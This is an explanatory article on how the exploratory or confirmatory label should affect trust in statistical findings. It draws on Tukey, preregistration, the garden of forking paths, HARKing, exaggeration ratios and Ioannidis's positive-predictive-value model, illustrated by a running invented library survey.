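# Exploratory and confirmatory research: how the label should change the weight given to statistical findings

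## What do "exploratory" and "confirmatory" mean, and where did the distinction come from?

In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher chooses a hypothesis and a method of testing it before seeing the data. In an exploratory analysis, the data influence which questions, groups or models the researcher examines. The two terms became common mostly through the American statistician John Tukey, who developed his account of exploratory analysis in the 1960s and 1970s. Since about 2010, researchers have also used the terms as a rough sign of quality, especially in psychology, where they disagree about how much to trust a result that nobody had planned to look for.

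In an invented survey, a university librarian asks 200 students whether they are satisfied with the library's opening hours. Of the 100 who live on campus, 60 are satisfied, and of the 100 who commute, 45 are, which is a gap of 15 percentage points.

Suppose she had expected this. The library shuts at six and many commuters only arrive for late classes, so before sending out the forms she wrote down that commuters would be less satisfied and that she would compare the two groups with a single test. Her analysis is then confirmatory. Suppose instead that she had expected nothing in particular. The form also asked about age, subject, year of study, paid work and other things, enough to divide the students in twenty different ways, and she went through the divisions until she noticed the commuters. She thought of the explanation about late classes only afterwards. In that case her analysis is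 exploratory. The 200 answers, the gap and the output of the statistical software are the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the table of results cannot tell which kind of analysis she did.

### The statistical terms

The software prints a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Here, "no effect" means that residents and commuters in the whole student body are equally satisfied. Even if they were, about 3 in 100 surveys of this size would show a gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, because of chance in who filled in the form. The p-value is therefore about 0.03. The calculation assumes that there is no real gap, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption, though people often misread the p-value as a 3% chance that the gap is a fluke.

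Alpha is the false-positive rate that a researcher accepts in advance for one test, usually 0.05. Researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value falls below alpha, as the librarian's does. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. If the true figures among all students were 60% and 45%, a survey with 100 students in each group would reach significance only about 57% of the time. With 25 in each group, as can happen when a researcher splits a survey into subgroups, power drops to about 18%.

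The librarian who tested twenty ways of dividing the students also has to consider the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. Suppose none of the divisions made any real difference to satisfaction and the tests were independent. Each test would have a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance that all twenty avoid one would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves a 64% chance of at least one "significant" gap where none exists. Real divisions overlap (older students are more likely to commute, for example), which lowers the figure, but it stays far above 5% unless the twenty divisions are nearly identical.

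In *Confirmatory versus Exploratory Research*, a guide for investigators at Columbia University, Potts, Duong and Lee advise caution with exploratory results for two reasons. The risk of false positives is higher, so a difference found by searching the data may be noise. The sample may also be too small to detect an effect in an outcome that the study was not built around, so finding no difference may only mean that the groups were small.

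### Tukey's account

Tukey came to statistics from chemistry and then pure mathematics, partly through work on weapons problems during the Second World War (Hoaglin, 2003, *John W. Tukey and Data Analysis*). His starting point was how little of the statistics of his day helped anyone to find things out, not the problem of false positives. Mathematical statisticians were proving that particular procedures were optimal under stated assumptions, which Tukey argued in *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) was a small part of the job. He defined data analysis to include planning data collection, the procedures themselves, and interpreting the results, with inference from a sample to a population as only one portion. He wanted analysts to "seek for scope and usefulness rather than security" and to accept being wrong moderately often. In the paper's most quoted line, he prefers an approximate answer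 to the right question over "an exact answer to the wrong question".

Tukey told analysts to keep using confidence statements and significance tests for what he called "confirmatory appraisal" of observations. He objected to "sanctification," his term for using formal procedures to put conclusions beyond criticism.

The word "exploratory" became attached to the other part of the work through his teaching. Friendly (2022), in *Rememberances of Things EDA*, a history drawn from the recollections of Tukey's students and colleagues, dates the first version of the material to a Princeton course in the autumn of 1968. A preliminary edition in three photocopied volumes followed in 1970 and 1971, and the book *Exploratory Data Analysis* in 1977. (One of Friendly's correspondents, the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler, thinks the book itself had almost no impact, because by then the photocopies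 and the students had already spread its contents.)

In a 1993 lecture, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, Tukey listed what had been most visible in the book: new ways of drawing data, simple arithmetic, an insistence that every description of the data is incomplete, and no probability, "either formal, or informal". One of the book's examples is New York City's yearly precipitation from 1872 to 1958. Plotted as dots, the values seem to have no pattern. Tukey smoothed them with methods whose basic step replaces each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours, and the smoothed curve rose and fell in spells of roughly a decade. He remarked that people who had looked at that curve might have done more to protect the city from the dry years of the 1960s.

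No test supports the curve, so we cannot tell from the plot whether the spells were a lasting feature of the city's climate or an accident of those particular years. Tukey accepted this uncertainty. One of the book's principles was a willingness to notice some things that had happened by chance along with things that would last.

In return, exploration can reveal things nobody expected. In the 1977 book, Tukey compared it to detective work and wrote that a picture is worth most "when it forces us to notice what we never expected to see". Behrens (1997), in *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis*, an introduction to Tukey's approach for psychologists, gives an example that nobody would have written a hypothesis about in advance. In 1961 the psychologist Cyril Burt reported average intelligence scores for fathers and sons in a range of social classes. In a table, the figures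 show an ordinary upward trend. When plotted, they fall on a line so straight that Behrens thinks it casts doubt on whether the data are genuine.

Tukey set the two activities side by side in a three-page article for teachers of statistics, *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (1980). Exploratory data analysis, he wrote there, consists in a flexible attitude and a habit of relying on pictures of the data, and teachers should not present it as "a bundle of techniques". Ideas come from earlier exploration more often than from flashes of inspiration, and finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. ("Explanatory" research, which means research into why something happens, is a different thing, though the words are easy to swap: the reference list of Dempster (2002), in *John W. Tukey as "philosopher"*, prints the 1980 title as "We need both explanatory and confirmatory".)

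In the 1980 article, confirmation is a much narrower idea than "using a significance test". *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (Hagen, 2018), an anthropologist's defence of exploration, quotes the key passage, according to which most truly confirmatory studies have no real alternative to "a single main question", and the researcher has to specify that question through the design, data collection, monitoring and analysis together. For the librarian, this means deciding beforehand whom to sample and how many, how to word the question, what to do with half-finished forms and which test to run. She can hardly make those decisions well without looking at earlier data, because even choosing the sample size requires a guess at how big the gap is likely to be.

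Tukey said that science needs both exploratory and confirmatory work. Exploration supplies the questions and the working knowledge that a planned test requires, but he wrote in the 1977 book that it "can never be the whole story". In the 1993 lecture he added that truly confirmatory work needs data that the researcher collects, or extracts from existing records, after formulating the question clearly. He gave controlled clinical trials as the usual example of a purely confirmatory main analysis, and he thought it often foolish not to run an exploratory analysis as well, to look for hints that might improve the next experiment. He also conceded that exploration may be the only option in fields where nobody can plan the data collection.

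This does not justify running many tests and calling the work exploratory. Behrens describes researchers who compute tests "on myriad possibilities", or who interpret an unexpected pattern as though they had predicted it, as working in a "pseudoconfirmatory" mode, because they pursue exploratory aims with confirmatory tools and conclusions. He writes that this "is not EDA" (exploratory data analysis). A librarian working in Tukey's spirit would have plotted the twenty comparisons side by side, checked how big the gaps were and whether a handful of odd forms produced them, and noted the commuters as something to ask about next term. Behrens allows her a loosely interpreted significance test along the way, but she should not treat its result as a finding.

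### How the replication debate changed the definition

Around 2010, psychologists began to worry seriously that many published effects did not reappear when researchers repeated the experiments. One suspected cause was that researchers had searched their data and then reported the results as if they had planned the analysis. Defining the distinction by a researcher's attitude towards data was of little help with this problem, because readers cannot observe that attitude.

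Wagenmakers, Kievit and colleagues (2012), in *An agenda for purely confirmatory research*, proposed a definition based on whether researchers chose an analysis before seeing the data. They observed that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis beforehand, and are then tempted to tune the method until they get the result they want. The amount of tuning varies a great deal between researchers, and reviewers can hardly ever tell how much has occurred. Wagenmakers and colleagues proposed that researchers preregister their studies, stating beforehand which analyses they intend to run. Only those analyses should be labelled "confirmatory", and they argued that the common statistical tests are valid only for those analyses (the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had made much the same argument in 1956). Researchers may run any other analyses they like, provided they label them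 exploratory. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a replication of a study on extrasensory perception.

Tukey's definition and that of Wagenmakers and colleagues agree on the clear cases. Under both, the librarian who predicted the gap and fixed one test did a confirmatory analysis. The definitions differ on the librarian who ran twenty tests and reported the smallest p-value. Behrens does not call that exploratory data analysis, but it is exploratory under the 2012 definition. The word now covers any analysis that the researcher did not fix in advance, whether a patient study of plots and residuals or a trawl for small p-values. A reader can therefore learn less about the quality of the work from the label alone than in Tukey's usage. However, the newer definition has the advantage that someone other than the author can check whether a plan existed before the data did.

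Preregistration lets readers check which analyses were planned. Before seeing the data, the researcher makes a time-stamped public record of the hypotheses and the analysis plan. The librarian's preregistration would state that she expects commuters to be less satisfied, how many students she will survey, how she will count those who tick "don't know", which forms she will discard, and which test and alpha she will use. She would post it in a public archive before the first form came back, so that a reader could later compare her report with it. She could still examine the other nineteen divisions, but she would have to report those analyses as unplanned.

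Critics sometimes confuse preregistration with Registered Reports, as *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, points out. A Registered Report is a type of journal article for which reviewers assess the methods, and the journal accepts the study in principle, before the researchers collect the data. Preregistration requires no reviewer or journal.

Researchers disagree about how much detail a preregistration needs. Hagen thinks that small changes in procedure can alter the outcome of a test so much that a confirmatory study has to preregister everything. His own goal, which he admits he has not yet reached, is to preregister the analysis code. Some statisticians see little point in separating exploratory from confirmatory analysis at all. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, regards both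 graphs and p-values as ways of checking a model.

### Between the two poles

Most real analyses are neither purely exploratory nor purely confirmatory. Wagenmakers and colleagues drew the two as ends of a continuum, in a figure reproduced in *A Perfect Storm*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind. The Texas sharpshooter is at the left end. He fires at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet holes. Researchers at this end find their hypothesis in the data, and the figure labels their statistics "wonky". Researchers at the right end publicly test a clear prediction with a preregistered plan. The librarian's survey could fall at any of several points along the continuum.

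| What the librarian fixed before seeing the answers | What she chose afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the questionnaire | The groups, the hypothesis and the test |
| That some group of students would be less satisfied than the rest | Which group |
| That commuters would be less satisfied than residents | How to count "don't know", and which forms to discard |
| The hypothesis, the counting rules and the test, in her own notes | Nothing, though readers have only her word for it |
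| The same, in a public time-stamped record | Nothing, and readers can check |

The third row probably causes the most trouble in practice. She can honestly say she made a prediction, but two or three small decisions she took after seeing the data may have moved the p-value across 0.05.

Tukey set out his own continuum in 1972, which Behrens describes. It runs from exploratory to confirmatory through a middle mode, "rough confirmatory" analysis, in which the analyst uses confidence intervals or tests to judge how accurate the patterns already found are. Tukey's scale classifies an analysis by its aim and strictness, whereas the 2012 scale is based on how much the data shaped the analysis. If the librarian calculates an interval for a gap she has just noticed, that analysis falls in the middle of Tukey's scale and towards the exploratory end of the 2012 scale.

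A single study can also occupy several positions. Behrens's example is an experiment with two or more factors, where the researcher has firm predictions about the effect of each factor separately but none about how they combine. A strict confirmatory analyst would test the separate effects and ignore the combinations. Behrens recommends testing the predictions strictly, then plotting the combinations and keeping anything unexpected as a hypothesis for the next experiment. The labels then belong to the individual analyses, not the whole study, and a reader needs to know which label applies to each. According to In-Mind, most published research mixes prediction and after-the-fact explanation in unknown proportions.

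## Why is a pattern found in the data weaker support than the same pattern predicted?

A p-value applies to a single test. A researcher who searches the data has many more opportunities to find a striking pattern by chance, and her readers usually see only the most striking one.

If the librarian predicted the commuters' dissatisfaction and ran one test, a gap as large as hers would turn up by luck in about 3 surveys in 100 (p = 0.034), so finding it is some evidence that the gap is real. If she instead tried twenty ways of dividing the students, she would have had many chances to find a gap that impressive by luck. Even if none of the divisions mattered, at least one of twenty independent tests would give a p-value that small about half the time (1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 0.50). The chance of at least one "significant" gap at the usual cut-off of 0.05 is 64%, as worked out earlier.

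A reader who saw all twenty results, nineteen of them not significant, would recognise that the one significant gap could easily be luck. If the librarian reports only the result for commuters, the reader doesn't know to allow for that.

### Star signs in a heart-attack trial

ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, tested aspirin in patients with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin died of heart or blood-vessel disease, against 1,016 of the 8,600 given a placebo. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a million trials. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the Lancet's editors wanted a table showing how well aspirin worked in different types of patient. The investigators agreed, on condition that the first line compared patients by birth sign.

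In that subgroup analysis, aspirin appeared not to help patients born under Libra or Gemini. The breast cancer trialists' group EBCTCG, which uses the case as a warning, reports 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo among these patients. That leaves 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 on placebo among patients born under the other ten signs, a large benefit.

Nobody had a theory that predicted aspirin would work differently for Libra and Gemini. The investigators singled out these signs because their results looked bad, and if the results for Leo and Pisces had looked bad, they would have reported those signs instead. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, each sign has roughly a 6% chance of showing more deaths on aspirin than on placebo, because it contains only a twelfth of the patients. The chance that at least one of the twelve signs does so is better than even.

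Readers can dismiss the star-sign result because they already have good reason to think that aspirin works the same way on Libras as on everyone else. Other subgroup results are harder to dismiss. In the same trial, aspirin also seemed not to help patients with diabetes or patients who had had an earlier heart attack, and these differences were about as large as the one between star signs. A doctor could easily have believed either result and withheld a useful drug. The investigators thought the result for earlier heart attacks implausible, since aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in those same patients.

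EBCTCG gives a second example from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. Atenolol seemed to cut deaths in the first two days by 71% among Leos, against an average of 24% for the other star signs. When the investigators counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

### One test can be enough

Researchers accused of searching their data for patterns often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that this is not a sufficient defence, because the researcher may have chosen that test based on the data and would have chosen a different one if the data had come out differently.

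The simplest case involves a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in one direction as evidence of an effect. Suppose the librarian sees in her forms that commuters are less satisfied than residents, then runs a one-sided test of whether commuters are less satisfied, with an alpha of 0.05. If residents had been less satisfied, she would have tested for that instead. When the two groups don't really differ, her procedure therefore gives a false positive in 10% of surveys, 5% in each direction, even though she runs only one test per survey.

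Choosing what to test from a graph can raise the false-positive rate as much as running twenty tests. If a researcher plots twenty gaps between groups and tests only the one that looks widest, her false-positive rate is about 64%, provided the groups are of similar size, because the widest gap also has the smallest p-value.

Gelman and Loken distinguish this from "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best result. They doubt that researchers do much fishing, and they regret using the word because people who know they did not fish conclude that they have nothing to worry about. In their invented example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths problem about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. She might find the pattern only among men and say that men are more ideological, or only among women and say that women might be more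 sensitive to context. She also has to decide what to do with independents. Any of these results would fit her theory, and whichever one she saw would lead her to an analysis that seemed obvious.

Two studies published in *Psychological Science* in 2013 examined women's behaviour across the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. They reported opposite effects in single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported one effect for all women. Beall and Tracy told critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But the hypothesis did not specify which days, women or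 shades to count, so a result for pink alone would also have fitted it.

A p-value depends on the probability of results that did not occur, so Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who use one cannot object to being criticised for what they would have done with data they never saw. A researcher might insist that she would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, in which case they ask why she did not preregister it. Or she might say that the analysis did follow the data, and that a paper should report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this answer, but they think she then has to give up the p-value, because she can no longer say that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

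The American Statistical Association warned in its 2016 statement on p-values that nobody can draw valid conclusions from them without knowing how many analyses the researchers ran and which ones. Gelman (2016) agreed in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, but argued that a reader also needs to know which analyses the researchers would have run if the data had been different.

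That list is usually impossible to draw up. *Preregistration*, a chapter of a textbook on experiments, notes that five decisions with five defensible options each allow 3,125 different analyses. Outsiders also cannot easily work out afterwards which choices mattered. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping such choices, cites a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which independent teams worked on the same question. The choices that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% was unexplained.

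### How quickly small choices add up

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured the effect of a few choices that psychologists routinely make. They simulated experiments with random numbers, so no real effect existed, and analysed each one as a flexible researcher might. For each kind of flexibility, they ran 15,000 simulations and counted how often at least one analysis reached significance. A single fixed test would reach significance 5% of the time.

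| What the researcher allows herself | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| (A) Two related outcomes: report either one, or their average | 9.5% |
| (B) Test with 20 people per condition; if not significant, add 10 per condition and test again | 7.7% |
| (C) Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| (D) Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
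| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of the four choices is outrageous, and each alone adds about 3 to 8 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Together they make a false positive more likely than not. Even with a stricter cut-off of p < 0.01, a researcher who uses all four still gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

Many researchers Simmons and colleagues spoke to believed that checking the results during data collection, and stopping once they were significant, did little harm. In a survey they cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to doing this. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 people per condition and tested after every addition, up to a limit of 50, obtained a significant result 22% of the time.

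Simmons and colleagues also produced a false positive with real people. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. The researchers reported that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040, which would mean that the song had changed when people were born. Later in the article, they disclosed that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the students had answered eleven other questions, and that the researchers had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants. The difference was significant only after an adjustment for the age of each student's father. Without it, the p-value was 0.33.

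The 61% figure applies when there is no effect to find and the researcher uses all four kinds of flexibility, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are false. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many later articles nonetheless quoted the work as a sign that the psychological literature has a high rate of false positives.

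### HARKing

In the short version of the Beatles study, Simmons and colleagues deliberately called the age difference "the predicted effect" to imitate a common habit. Kerr (1998) named this habit in *HARKing (Hypothesizing After the Results are Known)* and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on, or informed by, one's results as if one had held it beforehand.

The librarian who noticed the commuters only after trying many divisions would be HARKing if she wrote in her introduction that she had expected them to be dissatisfied because of their late classes. Her explanation could still be correct, and there is nothing wrong with thinking of it afterwards. But if she conceals that it came second, readers have no reason to ask how many other groups she looked at, or whether she could have explained a gap for older students just as easily.

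HARKing also makes other kinds of flexibility easier to defend. *Preregistration* gives the example of a researcher who finds that a treatment works in men but not in women, thinks of a reason for the difference, and then uses that reason to justify having split the sample by sex. Kerr's survey data suggested that at least some forms of HARKing were common and that researchers widely regarded them as inappropriate. He suspected that HARKing does more harm than good, but he considered the question complex and in need of research and debate.

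### Selected estimates are too large

Even if the commuters really are a little less satisfied, the gap the librarian reports is likely to be too large, because searching the data for patterns tends to pick out differences that are inflated by chance.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth through chance in sampling. For her gap it is about 7 percentage points. To be significant at 0.05, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means a gap of about 14 points. Now suppose that the true gap is 7 points, exactly one standard error. A survey that measured it perfectly would not reach significance. The surveys that do find a significant gap in the right direction are those where chance has at least doubled it, and their average can be worked out from the normal curve. In units of the standard error it is

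1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 1 + 0.252 / 0.169 ≈ 2.5,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the area to the left of a point, and 0.96 is the distance from the true value to the cut-off. Significant surveys would on average put the gap at about 17 points, 2.5 times the truth.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, use the term "exaggeration ratio" for the average factor by which statistically significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect. A study whose true effect equals one standard error has 17% power, so about five in six such studies would find no significant effect and the sixth would greatly overestimate the effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that exaggeration always grows as power falls, which had previously been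 shown only by simulation.

They also proved that this exaggeration grows as the cut-off becomes stricter, so correcting for searching makes it worse. If the librarian allows for her twenty tests by requiring a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), she will have far fewer false positives. But a true gap of 7 points would then pass only if it appeared as at least 21 points, and the estimates that passed would average about 3.4 times the true gap.

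Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, which found that the most attractive parents had a girl first 56% of the time, against 48% for other parents, a difference of 8 points (p = 0.015). Other research on the sex ratio at birth finds differences of around 1 point or less for most factors, and up to about 3 points under extreme deprivation. If the true difference between attractive and other parents were as much as 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it about eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

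The calculation depends on a guess about the size of the true effect, based on information from outside the study. Gelman has since said he would not use it in practice. This surprised Lakens (2025, *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*), because the 2014 article had recommended it both before and after data collection.

Paying attention only to significant results exaggerates effects, even when the studies were planned. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the first or primary result of 23,747 randomised medical trials. They estimated that the median power was 13%, and that a trial with that power, if it reached significance, would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9. Exploration usually makes the exaggeration worse, because a researcher who divides her data into subgroups lowers the power of each comparison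 and then picks out the largest gap. How much a reader should discount a finding for this exaggeration, and for the risk of a false positive, depends on further assumptions.

### Using the same data twice

Brain imaging is especially vulnerable to selection. A scanner that tracks brain activity often divides the brain into around 100,000 small blocks called voxels. If a researcher tests each one at a threshold of 0.001, about a hundred will pass by luck alone. *Preregistration* describes how researchers deliberately left out any correction for this and found "brain activity" in a dead salmon.

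Most imaging researchers correct for the number of voxels they test. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) show that this correction does not prevent "double dipping", their term for using the same data to choose voxels and then to analyse them. They simulated a brain region that was equally active in two conditions, A and B, and inactive in two others, C and D. They selected the voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a proper correction, and then tested whether those voxels responded more to A than to B. The true responses were equal, but the test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected. The selection had found the right region but had also included voxels at its edges whose A readings were high by chance, and the second test used those same readings.

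Kriegeskorte and colleagues then read every 2008 paper in five leading journals that used this kind of scan, 134 in all. They found at least one analysis of this sort in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted analysis and the distortion may be small. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related kind of circular reasoning, presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade.

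The distortion can also be large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used real brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They chose voxels using all the scans, then trained a program on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The program seemed to identify both the kind of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Holding back half of the scans for the test did not help, because those scans had already influenced the choice of voxels.

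When they chose the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%. On the real scans, the program could no longer identify which judgement people were making, but it still identified the kind of object about 75% of the time.

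## How much should a reader discount a result labelled exploratory?

Two results can both be labelled "exploratory" and deserve very different amounts of trust. The librarian who tried twenty ways of dividing her students and then reported the finding for commuters has an exploratory result. So does a colleague at another university who had read commuters' complaints about the closing time, expected them to be dissatisfied, ran that one comparison, and never wrote the plan down. A reader should discount the colleague's result less, because the colleague tested one prediction instead of searching through twenty comparisons.

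The discount depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the data came in, how many alternatives the researcher looked at, and how she chose which results to report. Readers rarely know all of this, but they can make rough guesses and check how much the discount changes when they vary those guesses.

### How plausible the hypothesis was

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

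posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The prior odds are the odds that the hypothesis is true before anyone sees the data, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if there is no effect. If a reader knows only that a result is significant, the Bayes factor is power divided by alpha. A test with 80% power reaches significance 80% of the time when the effect is real and, at an alpha of 0.05, 5% of the time when it is not, so a significant result multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16.

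Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, wrote this calculation as a probability:

PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α).

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the probability that a significant finding is true. R, the prior odds, is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested in a field. β is the probability that a test misses a real effect, so 1 − β is the power.

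If a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, a significant result raises its odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. If only one of 20 candidate hypotheses is true and the researcher has no idea beforehand which one, a significant result raises the odds of the tested hypothesis from 1:19 to 16:19, a probability of 0.46. Among 2,000 hypotheses of this second kind, 100 are true. The tests detect 80 of those and also produce 95 false positives among the other 1,900, so 80 of the 175 significant results, or 46%, are real.

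Two researchers could both plan their tests and use the same alpha and power, with one testing a likely idea and the other a far-fetched one. A significant result from a planned test of a far-fetched idea can easily be less credible than one from an unplanned test of a likely idea.

Low power also counts against exploratory results, because researchers who search their data often end up testing small subgroups. With 25 students in each group, the librarian's test had about 18% power. A significant result would then multiply the odds that the effect is real by only 3.6, and the probability that it is real would drop from 0.46 to 0.16.

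Ioannidis gives the example of a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, of which perhaps ten have one. At 60% power, a variant that reaches p < 0.05 is twelve times as likely to be one of the ten as it was before the study, but the probability is still only about 0.1%.

### How the researcher chose what to report

These figures assume that every result is what an honest single test would have produced. Ioannidis added a term for the cases where it is not. He defined bias, u, as the proportion of analyses that should not have yielded a positive finding but that researchers present as positive anyway, whether through selective reporting, flexible analysis or poor design. The formula becomes

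PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / ((1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α)).

If one hypothesis in 20 is true and u is 30%, the probability that a positive finding is true falls from 0.46 to 0.12. Among the 2,000 hypotheses, bias raises the number of real effects reported from 80 to 86, because it turns a few missed effects into findings, but it raises the number of false ones from 95 to about 637.

| Prior odds | No bias | u = 10% | u = 30% |
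|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 1:4 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 1:19 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1:99 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

*Probability that a positive finding is true, at power 0.8 and alpha 0.05.*

The value of u is a guess, but the simulations by Simmons and colleagues can be used to judge its size. In them, a researcher who combined three common kinds of flexibility got a false positive 30.9% of the time instead of 5%, which corresponds to a u of about 27%. With all four kinds, u would be about 59%. So a u of 30% is roughly what one would expect if everyone in a field habitually used three of them, and it is probably too high for a field where most people don't.

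Ioannidis used the formula to estimate how likely a positive finding is to be true in different kinds of study. His estimate was about 85% for a well-run, adequately powered randomised trial of a treatment with even prior odds, and about 20% for a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology with prior odds of 1:10. The gap between these figures is not a standard discount for exploratory results, because part of it comes from the assumed bias, u, which is 10% for the trial and 30% for the exploratory study.

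Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response published under the same title, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but objected that the model treats every result with p ≤ 0.05 alike, even though a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05. For a test with 80% power, a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by only about 2.4, while a p-value of 0.001 multiplies them by about 100. With prior odds of 1:19, the probability that the hypothesis is true becomes 0.11 after a p-value of 0.05 and 0.84 after a p-value of 0.001. A reader who has the actual p-value should therefore use it.

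Goodman and Greenland also objected that, in the model, even a little bias removes most of a study's evidential value. With bias (u) at 10%, the factor of 16 falls to 5.7, and no study, however large, can get above 10. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work for any alpha and that the probabilities in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, so he had not claimed that no study can be convincing. He also stated that as random error shrinks towards zero, PPV can rise no higher than 1 − u/(R + u), which is 0.15 when the prior odds (R) are 1:19 and u is 30%.

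The ceiling exists because, in the model, researchers can turn a null result into a positive one equally easily at any significance level. That seems reasonable for results just under 0.05, where dropping a few participants may be enough, but much less so for a p-value of one in a million.

### How many alternatives the researcher tried

Ioannidis also considered several teams testing the same hypothesis independently, when a reader hears only that at least one of them got a significant result. The same calculation fits one researcher who tries a hypothesis in several independent ways. For n attempts, the Bayes factor is

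(1 − βⁿ) / (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

At 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, learning that at least one attempt gave a significant result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16 if there was one attempt, 4.4 if there were five and 1.6 if there were twenty. One success is therefore almost no evidence if a researcher could have made twenty attempts. These figures assume independent attempts. Analyses of a single data set overlap, so the factor would fall more slowly, though it would still fall.

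Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that each study is as credible as it was before other teams' studies appeared, and that his proof shows only that more studies produce more false positives in total.

How much to discount a result for the number of tests run depends on whether the reader sees the failures. Suppose that five independent studies, each with 80% power, test a hypothesis at the 5% level and only one reaches significance. If a reader learns only that at least one study succeeded, the odds in favour of the hypothesis rise by a factor of 4.4. If she sees all five results, the odds fall by a factor of about 32, because studies with that much power would rarely fail four times out of five if the effect were real.

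An independent replication can restore much of the lost credibility. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) extended Ioannidis's calculation to replications. In the example with one true hypothesis among 20, a second significant result from a planned test with 80% power multiplies the odds by 16 again, which raises the probability that the finding is true from 0.46 to 0.93. Starting from the 0.12 calculated with bias, the probability rises to 0.68. But Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which researchers had consistently replicated only six of the 166 links they had studied at least three times.

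### Whether it matters when the hypothesis came

The Bayes factor depends on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and that probability is the same whether the librarian thought of the hypothesis about commuters before or after reading the forms. Suppose the hypothesis is that commuters are less satisfied, by an amount that is probably under 20 percentage points. Her observed gap of 15 points then gives a Bayes factor of about 5 in either case.

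The psychologist Dienes (2016) argues from this that only the data and the theory matter, "not their timing". But he thinks timing is a stand-in for other things that do affect the calculation, so he does not conclude that readers should trust exploratory results as much as planned ones.

The discount depends partly on the hypothesis's prior odds. The librarian who predicted the gap had a reason, because the library shuts before the late classes. If that reason makes the hypothesis as likely as not, a Bayes factor of 5 raises its probability to 0.83. If commuting were just one of twenty ways to divide the students, and only one of the twenty mattered, the same Bayes factor would raise it only to 0.21. But a reader can assess the reason for herself. If she already knows that hundreds of commuters have classes until eight, she can give the hypothesis good prior odds even if the librarian thought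 of it only after seeing the data.

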